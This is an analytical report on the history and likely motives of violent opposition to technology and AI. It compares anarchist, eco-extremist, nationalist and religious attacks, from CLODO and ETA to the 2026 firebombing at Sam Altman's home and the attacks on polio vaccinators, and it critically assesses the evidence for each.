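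Violent attacks on computer companies predate the AI industry. Between 1980 and 1983, a French group named CLODO set fire to computer companies' offices around Toulouse and said that the powerful used computers to keep files on people and repress them. Its members described themselves as computer workers. If that was true, they are a precedent for violence by insiders, which Veilleux-Lepage has not yet found in the AI industry. In 2010, Swiss police stopped three people carrying explosives meant for an IBM nanotechnology laboratory near Zurich, and a court convicted them the following year.

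The best-documented anarchist attack on a person took place in Genoa on 7 May 2012, when two men on a motorcycle shot Roberto Adinolfi, chief executive of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg. He survived. A cell of the Informal Anarchist Federation claimed the shooting in a letter, calling it an attack on the nuclear industry. An Italian court convicted Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai in 2013, so the attribution no longer depends on the letter.

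Attacks on infrastructure are far more common. The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), a German anarchist network, has carried out at least 13 since 2011, by Lubrano's count, mostly on railways and power lines. In March 2024 it burned a pylon that supplied Tesla's factory at Grünheide, outside Berlin. Production stopped for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. In spring 2025, after a call on anarchist blogs to "burn a Tesla", arsonists attacked dealerships in cities including Toulouse, Rome and Berlin. At the same time, peaceful crowds were protesting against Elon Musk's role in the American government, and an observer could easily have confused the two.

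Lubrano also describes these cases, with motives taken from the attackers' own statements:

| Date and place | Target | Reported effect | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Grenoble | Power supply to two electronics companies | Thousands of people and hundreds of businesses lost power | The companies' part in policing and "enslavement" |
| 2024, France | High-speed railways at the opening of the Paris Olympics | About 800,000 passengers affected | Nationalism and mass policing at the Games |
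| 2025, Cannes area | Substation and pylons during the film festival | About 160,000 homes affected | The festival and nearby technology factories |
| November 2025, Meudon | Building site of an AI data centre | Arson at the site | The owner's alleged links to surveillance and the war in Gaza |
| April 2026, Pisa | Building site of a university technology centre | Incendiary attack | Research that serves war |
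| April 2026, around Bourges | Electrical sites supplying arms factories | Power cut at the factories | Technology's link to war |

Few of these motives concern AI alone. The attackers at Meudon targeted an AI campus because of a war and a surveillance system, and attacking a conventional arms supplier might have served their purpose about as well. Building fewer data centres might therefore not have reduced the number of attacks.

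**Eco-extremists** have been less careful about whom they hurt. The main group, Individualists Tending to the Wild (known by its Spanish initials, ITS), appeared in Mexico in 2011. That August, a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. ITS claimed responsibility and denounced nanotechnology research. The group borrowed heavily from Kaczynski in its early texts, but later dropped his hope of a revolution and defended indiscriminate attacks. According to Lubrano, it claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined.

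A group's claim of responsibility is poor evidence when the group gains from seeming dangerous. Lubrano attributes the 2011 killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico to ITS. The researcher killed that year whose death ITS claimed was Ernesto Méndez Salinas, who worked at a biotechnology institute in Cuernavaca. ITS claimed the killing only in early 2013, more than a year after gunmen shot him. People also attribute the fatal stabbing of José Jaime Barrera Moreno, a chemistry employee at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, in 2016 to ITS mainly because the group claimed it. In 2017 ITS claimed to have killed Lesvy Berlín Osorio, a young woman who died on the same campus, but a court later convicted her boyfriend.

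At least one of the group's claims of murder was therefore false, which makes the others less credible. The group may have killed people, but the evidence for this is too weak to serve as the standard proof that opponents of technology murder scientists. Kaczynski's convictions are much better evidence.

The evidence in Chile is stronger. In January 2017 a parcel bomb claimed by ITS exploded at the home of Óscar Landerretche, the head of the state copper company Codelco, and injured him slightly. In 2019 Chilean prosecutors charged a man over that bomb and another that had wounded people at a bus stop in Santiago. People waiting for a bus don't represent technology in any useful sense, so the second bomb suggests how an attacker can come to accept a wider range of victims once he holds everyone in a modern city responsible for technology.

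**Eco-fascists** belong to the far right. Lubrano associates them with attacks on phone masts and other communications equipment in Canada, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The link is rather loose, since many of the people who burned masts over the Covid-19 rumour had no known far-right ties. Gunmen who expressed eco-fascist ideas have killed far more people than any of the anarchists above. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 described himself as an eco-fascist, but he was attacking Muslims rather than technology. His case is strong evidence that someone with eco-fascist beliefs can want mass death, but it doesn't show that hostility to technology was the reason.

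Some attackers don't belong to any of these milieus. In 2021 Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan who had talked about his plans on a militia forum, pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He hoped to disable much of the internet and provoke a reaction that would turn Americans against what he called an oligarchy. An undercover FBI agent had given him fake explosives, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Pendley targeted the data centre because the government and large companies depended on it, not because he opposed computing itself.

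### The attacks of 2026

In early January 2026, arsonists burned power cables in south-west Berlin and cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, some of them for days in freezing weather. It was the most disruptive attack attributed to the Vulkangruppe. Lubrano reports that the group presented it as a blow against the fossil-fuel industry and the electricity demand of AI data centres. The attribution is based on that statement, not on a conviction. Arson on pylons near the Adlershof technology park in the same city had caused a similar blackout in 2025.

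AI was thus one of two stated reasons for the power cut, which mostly affected ordinary residents. It left pensioners without heating, which conflicted with the attackers' aim of defending the public from data centres. The attackers may have regarded this hardship as unavoidable or misjudged how far the damage would spread, but either way they put lives at risk without targeting anyone.

On 3 April Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. The suspect ran an Instagram account, Nature_Pilled, with more than 200,000 followers. According to the allegations that Lubrano summarises, he shared instructions for explosives and 3D-printed weapons and called for the destruction of technological society. Most of the followers will do nothing more than follow the account, so the size of the audience is a poor measure of the number of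 potential attackers. The alleged instructions are more worrying, since a single follower could use them.

Three days later someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "no data centers". Gibson had expressed support for a proposed data centre in a residential part of the city. According to the Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), the shots woke him. The note is strong evidence of a motive, but it doesn't identify the shooter or show whether the objection was to AI, electricity bills or noise. Lubrano writes that the shooting was "reportedly" linked to the data-centre dispute. The choice of a councillor fits Veilleux-Lepage's prediction about unguarded targets, but a single case is weak evidence for it.

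Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They say that at about four in the morning on 10 April he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, setting fire to an exterior gate, and that less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters. The complaint, as described in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), includes images of a man hitting the building's glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested him and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

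The document is the main evidence of motive. It contained the names and addresses of AI executives, and court papers quoted by Fortune (2026) include a passage on "our impending extinction". According to the Soufan Center, the author called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors. He also allegedly wrote that he had to set an example if he was going to ask others to commit crimes. Months earlier, according to Lubrano, Moreno-Gama had suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives in a podcast interview, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson.

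If these accounts are accurate, Moreno-Gama had adopted all four premises of the argument from extinction to violence. He had also joined a group that rejected its conclusion and campaigns for a pause in AI development, and he posted regularly on its Discord server. The group condemned the attack, as did many other organisations concerned about AI. He had evidently encountered their message of non-violence, but if he did what prosecutors allege, it didn't stop him. It may well have stopped other people, but there would be no record of them.

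HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) lists the federal charges against Moreno-Gama as attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes Molotov cocktails under American law. Courthouse News lists eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). Judge Kenneth Wine ordered him held before trial, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public and mentioning a "lengthy" period of planning.

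In June police were looking for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, describes a young woman who phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. Such a call has many innocent explanations, but if she did help with the attack, most commentary was wrong to assume that he acted alone.

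His lawyer said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of an ordinary prosecution. The defence was not seeking diversion at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

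Psychosis and ideology can both contribute to an attack. A person can take an argument from a public debate and act on it because illness has weakened his normal restraint. But if the defence is right that the attacker was psychotic, the case is less useful for predicting the behaviour of people who believe AI will cause human extinction, because very few of them are psychotic.

### Counting anti-AI violence

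Nobody knows how many attacks on technology there have been. Lubrano finds no comprehensive database, and terrorism databases list many of the relevant cases under "left-wing", "anarchist", "right-wing" or "environmentalist". Researchers have often classified even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Lubrano wants researchers to recode the old cases.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has the most relevant count for the United States. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, October 2026) examines the violence against AI so far alongside how earlier terrorist causes emerged. CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) includes disrupted plots as well as attacks, so it can count a case like Pendley's, in which nothing exploded. It covers only the United States, so it excludes Berlin, Meudon and most of the other sabotage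 described above.

Because there are so few cases, the definition of terrorism matters a great deal. Byman and McCabe (2025), in *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, counted 750 attacks and plots between 1994 and July 2025. They define terrorism as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by someone outside government who pursues political goals by spreading fear widely. The Altman attack would meet that definition if prosecutors prove their account. The Indianapolis shooting probably would too, because the note could frighten any councillor with a similar vote ahead. Activists who stop driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets would not, because they use no violence.

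Other cases are harder to classify. On Christmas Day 2020 a man killed himself by blowing up his camper van outside an AT&T building in Nashville, which cut off telephone service over a wide area. The FBI concluded that he had wanted to die and held eccentric beliefs, and found no broader political aim. In 2025 demonstrators in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country (The Soufan Center, 2025). The protests had begun partly because the government had blocked social media. A database that recorded only the target would list the demonstrators as opponents of technology, although many of them were demanding more access to it.

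HSToday's discussion of anti-tech extremism mentions the Zizians, a small American group with roots in online communities concerned about AI. Prosecutors have charged people connected with the group over the deaths of a California landlord and a US border agent in January 2025, neither of whom worked in technology. Counting these deaths as anti-AI violence would require classifying cases by the suspects' beliefs, regardless of who the victims were.

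Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, objected to CSIS's count of left-wing attacks because its flaws could feed false narratives about political violence. CSIS says that coding terrorism unavoidably involves judgement and warns that its current data may not reproduce its older figures. Chance adds to the uncertainty for a cause as new as opposition to AI. If a researcher counts two attacks in a year, and attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, the standard 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about one attack every four years to about seven a year. An increase from none to two is therefore consistent with either a rapidly growing threat or almost no change.

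European figures are larger but include attacks with no connection to technology. According to Europol numbers that Lubrano cites, left-wing and anarchist terrorism accounted for 46 percent of all completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. These are shares of a total that changes from year to year.

### People as symbols, infrastructure as a lever

Since Kaczynski, attackers have mainly targeted people and infrastructure. They choose people as symbols, as Adinolfi was of nuclear power and Altman of AI, and hope the publicity will persuade others to copy them. Anarchists have called this "propaganda of the deed" since the 19th century. Attacks on infrastructure have a more practical purpose, because burning a cable can stop a factory that is too well guarded to attack directly. The Counter Extremism Project notes that a data centre also depends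 on substations, water supplies, contractors and transport routes, most of which are harder to protect than the building itself.

Lubrano believes that both kinds of attack tend to escalate, because publicity inspires imitators and people who want collapse will try to cause larger failures. Escalation is plausible but far from inevitable. The ELF faded after arrests, ITS became less active, and the Vulkangruppe has spent 15 years attacking property. Kaczynski became a more skilled bomb-maker, and his last two bombs each killed someone, but he never tried to destroy an airliner again.

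The weapons have changed little. The Swing rioters used fire, and it is still the most common choice. Attackers use guns and homemade explosives mainly against people. All of these are cheap and familiar, and an attacker can prepare them alone. A biological weapon has none of those advantages, and an opponent of technology who wants to cause disruption can do so cheaply with arson.

Past attackers' choices don't rule out someone choosing differently in the future. Kaczynski's 16 bombs, the 48 attacks that ITS claimed and the Vulkangruppe's 13 make 77 cases, with no known use of a biological or nuclear weapon. A common statistical rule of thumb sets the upper limit on the rate of something that has never happened at three divided by the number of cases, which here is 3 ÷ 77, or about 4 percent per attack. The true rate is probably far lower, but these cases alone can't establish that, especially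 as a few people carried out many of them and some of the claims may be false.

Sabotage has also failed to bring down industrial civilisation. The Berlin attack cut off 45,000 homes in a city of nearly four million people, and engineers reconnected them within days. An attacker who wanted to slow a data centre might consider that a success, but one who wanted to end industrial civilisation would see that it had barely been interrupted. That person might then give up, keep burning cables, or look for a weapon that could cause mass deaths, which can't be reversed as a power cut can.

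## Religious and nationalist movements that have fought a technology

Most of the attackers described so far had no religious motive. Reading an ancient text literally does not generally make people dislike new machines, although people who imagine a violent revolt against AI often assume it does and picture fundamentalists leading it. Ancient texts contain no rulings on computers, so believers have to work out how their rules apply, and very strict groups have reached opposite answers. Religious and nationalist militants have still killed hundreds of people over particular technologies, usually because they believed the technology was an enemy's tool.

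### Strict believers and new machines

The Amish, about 400,000 Christians who live mostly in the United States, are the best-known group that refuses certain technologies. Each congregation has its own rules, and members judge a device by how it would affect family and community life. Many congregations allow batteries, diesel engines and compressed-air tools but forbid connecting to the public electricity grid. A family may be allowed a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the kitchen. Congregations can shun members who break the rules.

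The Amish reject more technology than almost anyone else in the rich world, yet they are pacifists and don't try to stop their neighbours from driving cars. So the amount of technology a group refuses is a poor guide to whether it will turn violent. A better guide is probably whether the group thinks everyone else must refuse it too, as Kaczynski did.

Many ultra-Orthodox rabbis permit only "kosher" phones, which block most of the internet, and small groups of zealots in Jerusalem have rioted outside shops that sell ordinary smartphones. These rioters object to the technology, or at least to what it can display, and care little who made it. But they want it removed only from their own neighbourhood, and a shopkeeper can satisfy them by changing his stock.

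Jihadists have killed far more people than opponents of technology, and they mostly embrace technology. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, cite research finding that Salafi-jihadists, the current that includes al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, conventionally treat technology as neutral, regardless of who developed it. They can therefore use drones developed by unbelievers while forbidding unbelievers' culture.

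Islamic State supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023. In March 2024, after the group's gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters then argued over whether believers could use tools that "disbelievers" had trained on their own data. Supporters kept using AI, but in later videos they blurred the presenter's face, apparently to follow a literal reading of a prohibition on depicting living beings.

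In June 2025 a magazine of the group's Afghan and Pakistani branch went further and described AI as a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The publisher soon retracted that phrase, possibly because other jihadists had ridiculed it, but left the rest of the article in circulation. The article began with people killed by AI-guided Israeli weapons in Gaza, then urged readers to use AI responsibly. A second article suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as a modest-fashion company. Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that AI has brought the group a larger audience or more recruits, but the articles show that their writers saw an enemy using AI to kill Muslims and wanted Muslims to have it as well.

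Broekaert and Clarke contrast jihadists with racist extremists, who are more suspicious of technology companies and prefer to build their own tools. Eco-fascists even revere Kaczynski, although he called himself their adversary, according to ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022). Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited scientists and was fascinated by advanced weapons. Groups that avoid machines are therefore a poor starting point when looking for religious groups that might seek a biological weapon.

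### What religious leaders and nationalists have said about AI

The Catholic Church has published the most on the subject. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that treats technology as a product of God-given human creativity but denies that machine intelligence is equivalent to human intelligence. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He wrote that disinformation had "found a powerful amplifier" in AI, according to excerpts in Newsday (2026). PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that he also denounced the "culture of power" behind the race to build it.

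Pope Leo's demand that the world "disarm" AI is a call for laws and a change of priorities, though out of context it could sound like a call to action against the people who make AI. He is pursuing these goals partly by talking to the companies. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch, and USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) traces the Vatican's talks with Silicon Valley executives back nearly a decade.

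American evangelicals have made similar distinctions. In May 2025 two of their leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. They supported the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

Nationalist politicians are split over AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and promised that America would keep its lead. Narendra Modi, India's Hindu nationalist prime minister, co-chaired the summit and said that his country was building its own large language model. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley told a conference of national conservatives that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanists want to use technology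 to surpass the limits of the human body and mind. A month later Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed the statement.

Vance and Bannon belong to the same political movement but want nearly opposite things from the AI industry, so nationalism is a poor predictor of whether someone opposes AI. Hawley and Bannon are lawful critics, even when their language is apocalyptic, because they are asking for legislation.

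Religious feeling can also limit where people want AI without turning them against it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 73 percent of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, a view compatible with using AI for other tasks.

### ETA and the Lemóniz nuclear plant

The deadliest nationalist campaign against a particular technology project took place in the Basque Country of northern Spain. In 1972, under the Franco dictatorship, the electricity company Iberduero planned to build nuclear plants at four sites in the region and neighbouring Navarre, including Lemóniz, on the coast 12 kilometres from Bilbao.

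The early opposition was peaceful and very large. *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)* (Serra Riera, 2026) describes a commission founded in May 1976 to stop the coastal plants by legal means. One of its members, José Allende, said a year later that it objected to putting so many reactors in such a small and crowded territory, not to nuclear energy as such. Campaigners complained that American rules would have kept a plant at least 42 kilometres from a city of Bilbao's size. In July 1977 between 150,000 and 200,000 people marched in Bilbao. Some chanted that nuclear plants meant deaths by the thousand, others chanted "Iberduero, to Madrid", and some expressed support for ETA, the armed Basque separatist group.

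Most of Iberduero's capital was Basque, but the crowd could still treat the company as an outsider because it had made its plans under a hated government in Madrid. The French sociologist Francis Jaureguiberry traces the same change through the movement's slogans. Between 1974 and 1976, local people defended their stretch of coast with the slogan "No, no, no". By the late 1970s the slogan was "Lemóniz or Euskadi" (Euskadi is the Basque name for the Basque Country), and the plant had become a question of national sovereignty.

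ETA had already begun to attack the site. In its first action, in June 1977, members got into the plant and destroyed equipment, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. On 17 March 1978 a bomb in the unfinished reactor killed two workers, Andrés Guerra and Alberto Negro, and injured two others, according to Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*. The reactor contained no fuel, so the explosion could not spread radiation. Another bomb killed a third worker in 1979.

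In January 1981 ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, and gave Iberduero a week to demolish the plant. When the company didn't, ETA killed him. In May 1982 gunmen murdered Ángel Pascual, the engineer who had taken over the project. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported that by then ETA had made nearly 100 bomb attacks on Iberduero's transformers and other installations, causing damage that cost $30 million to repair.

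ETA probably didn't care much about nuclear power. *El abrazo del oso* (López Romo, 2025) quotes an internal report from December 1977 in which ETA's military wing said that popular protest was ebbing and that the Spanish government's moderate reforms might take hold in the Basque Country. It had decided to seize the initiative to prevent this. The passage concerns ETA's whole campaign, and some members may also have feared radiation. But the regional Basque government, which nationalists also controlled, still wanted to finish the plant in 1982, so being a Basque nationalist evidently didn't determine whether someone wanted a reactor.

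In an article whose title means "the bear hug", López Romo describes how ETA embraced the anti-nuclear movement and suffocated it. Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia likewise describes a split, in which some campaigners withdrew and others became openly belligerent. An armed group with some other aim could similarly take over a campaign against data centres if it decided the cause was popular enough to be useful.

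ETA could still claim a success, because Lemóniz never opened. An ETA member quoted by López Romo credited both the organisation and street unrest. Money was probably a factor too. Spain had ordered more generating capacity than it needed, and in its 1984 nuclear moratorium the government also abandoned part-built reactors in places where ETA had no such campaign. ETA certainly delayed the plant and raised its cost, but nobody can know whether Iberduero would have finished it without ETA's campaign.

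### Attacks on polio vaccinators

In *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, Badizadegan and Thompson (2025) searched registries and news reports for attacks on polio vaccination between 1998 and 2024. They found 362 incidents, with 359 deaths, 358 injuries and 179 kidnappings. Pakistan accounted for 69 percent of the deaths and injuries, and Afghanistan for 15 percent. Attacks also occurred in Nigeria, where gunmen killed at least nine vaccinators in Kano in February 2013. The worst year was 2014, with 64 deaths, and 2024 had the second-highest number of incidents. These figures are probably too low, because registries miss some attacks and many victims never report them.

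The attacks have continued. On 3 November 2026, during a campaign to vaccinate 24 million Pakistani children against polio, men on a motorcycle killed two police officers on their way to guard vaccinators, according to ABC News' *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan* (2026). The day before, suspected militants had abducted four polio workers in another district.

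The Pakistani Taliban and other militants say that the polio vaccine is a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. In 2003 the same rumour led politicians in northern Nigeria to halt vaccination for about a year. *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio* (Kennedy, McKee and King, 2015) reports that the boycott caused an outbreak that reached 20 countries and cost more than $500 million to control. The politicians used no violence and did not want to spread polio, so people can cause a serious biological disaster by refusing a technology, without anyone making a weapon.

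Kennedy and colleagues also tested whether theology explains the militants' hostility. They reasoned that if it did, the hostility should have stayed roughly constant between 2003 and 2014, because the core teachings of Islam didn't change. They compared countries' polio cases, controlling for income, population, infant mortality, the rural share of the population and earlier cases. Countries with an Islamist insurgency had about a fifth as many polio cases as otherwise similar countries at the start of the period, and about 28 times as many at the end. Insurgency was associated with more polio cases only after 2011, when American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan.

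The exact multiples are unreliable because only about six countries had an Islamist insurgency in an average year, so Pakistan or Nigeria alone could change the result a great deal. Polio cases are also an indirect measure of militants' attitudes. An unchanging belief could still make people quicker to suspect a plot when something new alarms them. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Afghan Taliban fully supported the polio campaign when they governed the country in the 1990s, and prominent Islamist clerics in Pakistan issued religious rulings in favour of vaccination after militants banned it.

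In 2011, the suspicion of spying turned out to be partly true. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, where it believed bin Laden was hiding. The CIA hoped to obtain DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's dead sister. The health workers Afridi hired did not know this. It is still unclear whether they got any DNA. The *Guardian* exposed the operation in July 2011, and the Pakistani Taliban began telling people that vaccinators were American spies.

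To measure the damage, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared children born at different times in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, can be written as

effect = (after − before, high-support districts) − (after − before, low-support districts).

Comparing districts removes the effect of anything that changed vaccination equally across the country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coverage fell from 60 to 45 percent in high-support districts and stayed at 70 percent elsewhere. The estimated effect would be a loss of 15 percentage points, or a quarter of the original coverage. The actual estimates were a relative decline of 23 to 39 percent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support compared with those at the 10th.

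Vaccination teams had been about equally active in both kinds of district, so the decline came mainly from parents who no longer wanted the vaccine. The effect was larger for girls, which fits the rumour about sterilisation. The study can't separate the harm done by the CIA from that done by the Taliban's use of the story, since each made the other more effective, but it shows that hostility to a technology can rise quickly for political reasons. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* cites a survey in the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where only 25 percent of residents trusted vaccinators, compared with 61 percent in areas with little conflict.

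In June 2012 Hafiz Gul Bahadur, a militant commander in North Waziristan, banned polio drops until the United States stopped its drone strikes. His statement, as quoted by KFF, complained that the same people were killing women and children with drones and "spending millions on vaccination campaign". Local elders set their own condition, that the government first supply the area with electricity, according to Nasruminallah (2012), in *No polio drives in N Waziristan unless drone strikes stop*. The commander and the elders were both using the vaccine to bargain over other technologies, and neither demand concerned the vaccine's contents.

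*The Final Push for Polio Eradication* suggests that militants also targeted vaccinators to exploit the attention that foreign governments gave to eradication, and to stop strangers from going house to house. The militants therefore saw the vaccine mostly as an enemy's tool, but many parents came to fear the vaccine itself. Attacks on a technology's owner can leave a population afraid of the technology.

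### The anthrax hoaxes against abortion clinics

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing real anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, killing five people. Clayton Waagner, an escaped prisoner and militant opponent of abortion, exploited the scare in October and November by sending more than 550 letters containing a harmless white powder to abortion clinics and abortion-rights groups. He claimed in the letters that the powder was anthrax and that the Army of God had sent it, using a name that violent anti-abortion extremists had used since the 1980s. Clinics closed, and some staff went through decontamination. Police caught Waagner that December, and a jury convicted him in 2003.

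Waagner opposed abortion because he believed it was murder, not because he opposed medical technology, and he would have objected just as much to a method that needed no equipment. He chose his target because of his Christian beliefs and relied on the fear created by another person's attack. He had no laboratory and did not need one, because after the real anthrax letters nobody could safely ignore an envelope of powder.

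The case shows the danger of reading too much into threats. Waagner announced in June 2001 that he would kill as many abortion providers as he could, but the hundreds of envelopes he then sent could not infect anyone. If an AI company receives a letter that claims to contain a pathogen, it will most likely be a hoax too, and would be poor evidence for G4, the premise about obtaining a weapon. Such letters could still do a lot of harm. A few real cases, or even widespread talk of AI-designed germs, would make hoaxes more frightening and so more attractive to people who could never make a weapon.

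### AI as a foreign product

A few American and Chinese companies build the leading AI models, so most of the world's people use AI that foreigners made. The Lemóniz and Pakistan cases suggest that militants could come to hate AI for that reason, even if they had no objection to machine learning itself. They could also be mistaken about who owns the technology, as they were at Lemóniz, where the plant's owner, Iberduero, had Basque shareholders.

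Phone networks are perhaps a closer parallel than vaccines. In 2008 the Afghan Taliban demanded that mobile companies switch off their signals at night, because they believed foreign troops were using the signals to find fighters, and they attacked the masts of companies that refused. Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, attacked masts in 2012 and accused the phone companies of helping the security forces, though both it and the Taliban went on using phones.

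Some Islamic State supporters already suspect foreign AI services of spying on them, as the militants who shot vaccinators suspected vaccination campaigns. Broekaert and Clarke found a user on the group's chat server recommending AI models that run on a person's own computer, because a company such as OpenAI might report its customers to the authorities. By downloading a model, he could keep using the technology without relying on a foreign provider. Nobody in North Waziristan could do that with a vaccination campaign. When AI is this easy to copy, people who suspect its makers may be more likely to switch models than to attack anything.

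States have the same option on a larger scale. In August 2024 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader and a conservative cleric who distrusted the West, urged his government to master the deeper layers of AI. He warned that foreign powers might otherwise create an international agency for AI, like the one for nuclear energy, and make Iran ask permission to use the technology.

A proven abuse could make hostility to AI much worse. If a newspaper revealed that an intelligence agency had used an AI medical assistant to locate a wanted man, people might conclude that all such assistants were used for spying. The victims of any resulting violence would probably be local. Militants angry at the CIA killed Pakistani vaccinators and police officers because they were within reach, and ETA's bombs killed workers on a building site. For an American AI company, the closest equivalents would be its local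 staff, technicians at a regional data centre, or teachers and nurses whose employers had told them to use its products.

These cases give little support to G3, the premise about wanting mass death or collapse. A group that sees a technology as its enemy's tool wants to expel the enemy or take the tool. It can also set conditions for stopping, as Gul Bahadur did when he offered to lift his ban if the drone strikes ended. Some religious and nationalist militants do want to kill on a huge scale, but they wanted that before AI became an issue. AI might give them a new target and some new recruits without changing what they are willing to do.

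### The Taliban's internet shutdown

The Taliban, who have governed Afghanistan again since 2021, rejected fibre-optic internet on moral grounds in 2025. On 15 September the authorities in Balkh province announced that the Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had ordered a ban there to "prevent vice". Other provinces followed within two days. At 5pm on 29 September the whole country lost internet and mobile phone service for 48 hours. *Out of reach* (2025), a report by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), draws on interviews with 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces.

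Health workers told UNAMA that patients had died during the blackout because nobody could phone for help. In Laghman province, a hospital's ambulance broke down, staff had no way to call for another, and a woman with severe bleeding lost her baby. A doctor in Badghis said that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital could not call in more doctors. Women whose families insisted on being able to phone them risked losing permission to work. The blackout also hampered the government, whose police had to send messages by motorcycle.

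An official in northern Afghanistan claimed that internet applications had damaged the economic, cultural and religious foundations of society, according to The New Arab's *UN calls for Taliban to restore internet as Afghanistan goes dark*. Few governments, if any, have shown clearer hostility to a technology itself. But the Taliban were far from consistent. A year earlier, they had promoted the same 9,350-kilometre fibre network as a way to lift the country out of poverty (The National, 2025), and they continued to use messaging apps and social media themselves.

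Taliban leaders also seem to have disagreed about the ban. Akhundzada reportedly overrode officials who warned of the economic cost, and a Taliban official later told reporters that the prime minister had ordered the connection restored. The government never gave a coherent reason for the nationwide blackout. The National reports that the Taliban denied a ban and blamed worn-out cables, whereas UNAMA notes that a Taliban spokesman denied a news report attributing the shutdown to repairs. More selective restrictions followed. According to Amu TV, a later UN report described further blackouts as a realistic risk.

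A government that bans a technology at home can do terrible harm to its own people, but the ban gives it no reason to attack anyone else. The Taliban objected to what Afghans might see online and had no need to stop people in Pakistan or America from seeing it. A ruler who thinks the internet corrupts a nation might even be happy for his enemies to have it. The chain of events that could lead a state to attack begins instead with the belief that a technology will make a rival stronger. A government that uses force for that reason generally values the technology and may well have it already, as Israel had nuclear reactors of its own when it bombed one in Iraq in 1981.

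The difference depends on whether the feared harm can cross borders. A ruler who thinks AI corrupts the young can block it at the border and consider the problem solved, but if he fears human extinction, a ban at home barely protects his people, because an AI built abroad would be just as deadly.

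## Why an opponent of technology might want mass death

There has been little evidence so far for G3, the premise that some violent opponents of technology want mass death or the collapse of society. The Luddites wanted better pay, ETA wanted an independent Basque state, and the militants who shot polio vaccinators mostly wanted a foreign enemy gone. Kaczynski is the clearest exception. He wanted industrial society to collapse and accepted that many people would die. Other people have wanted far more death than he did, and two teenagers in Chicago got as far as growing bacteria to cause it. But hardly any of these people were mainly angry about technology.

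### Four aims and the weapons that fit them

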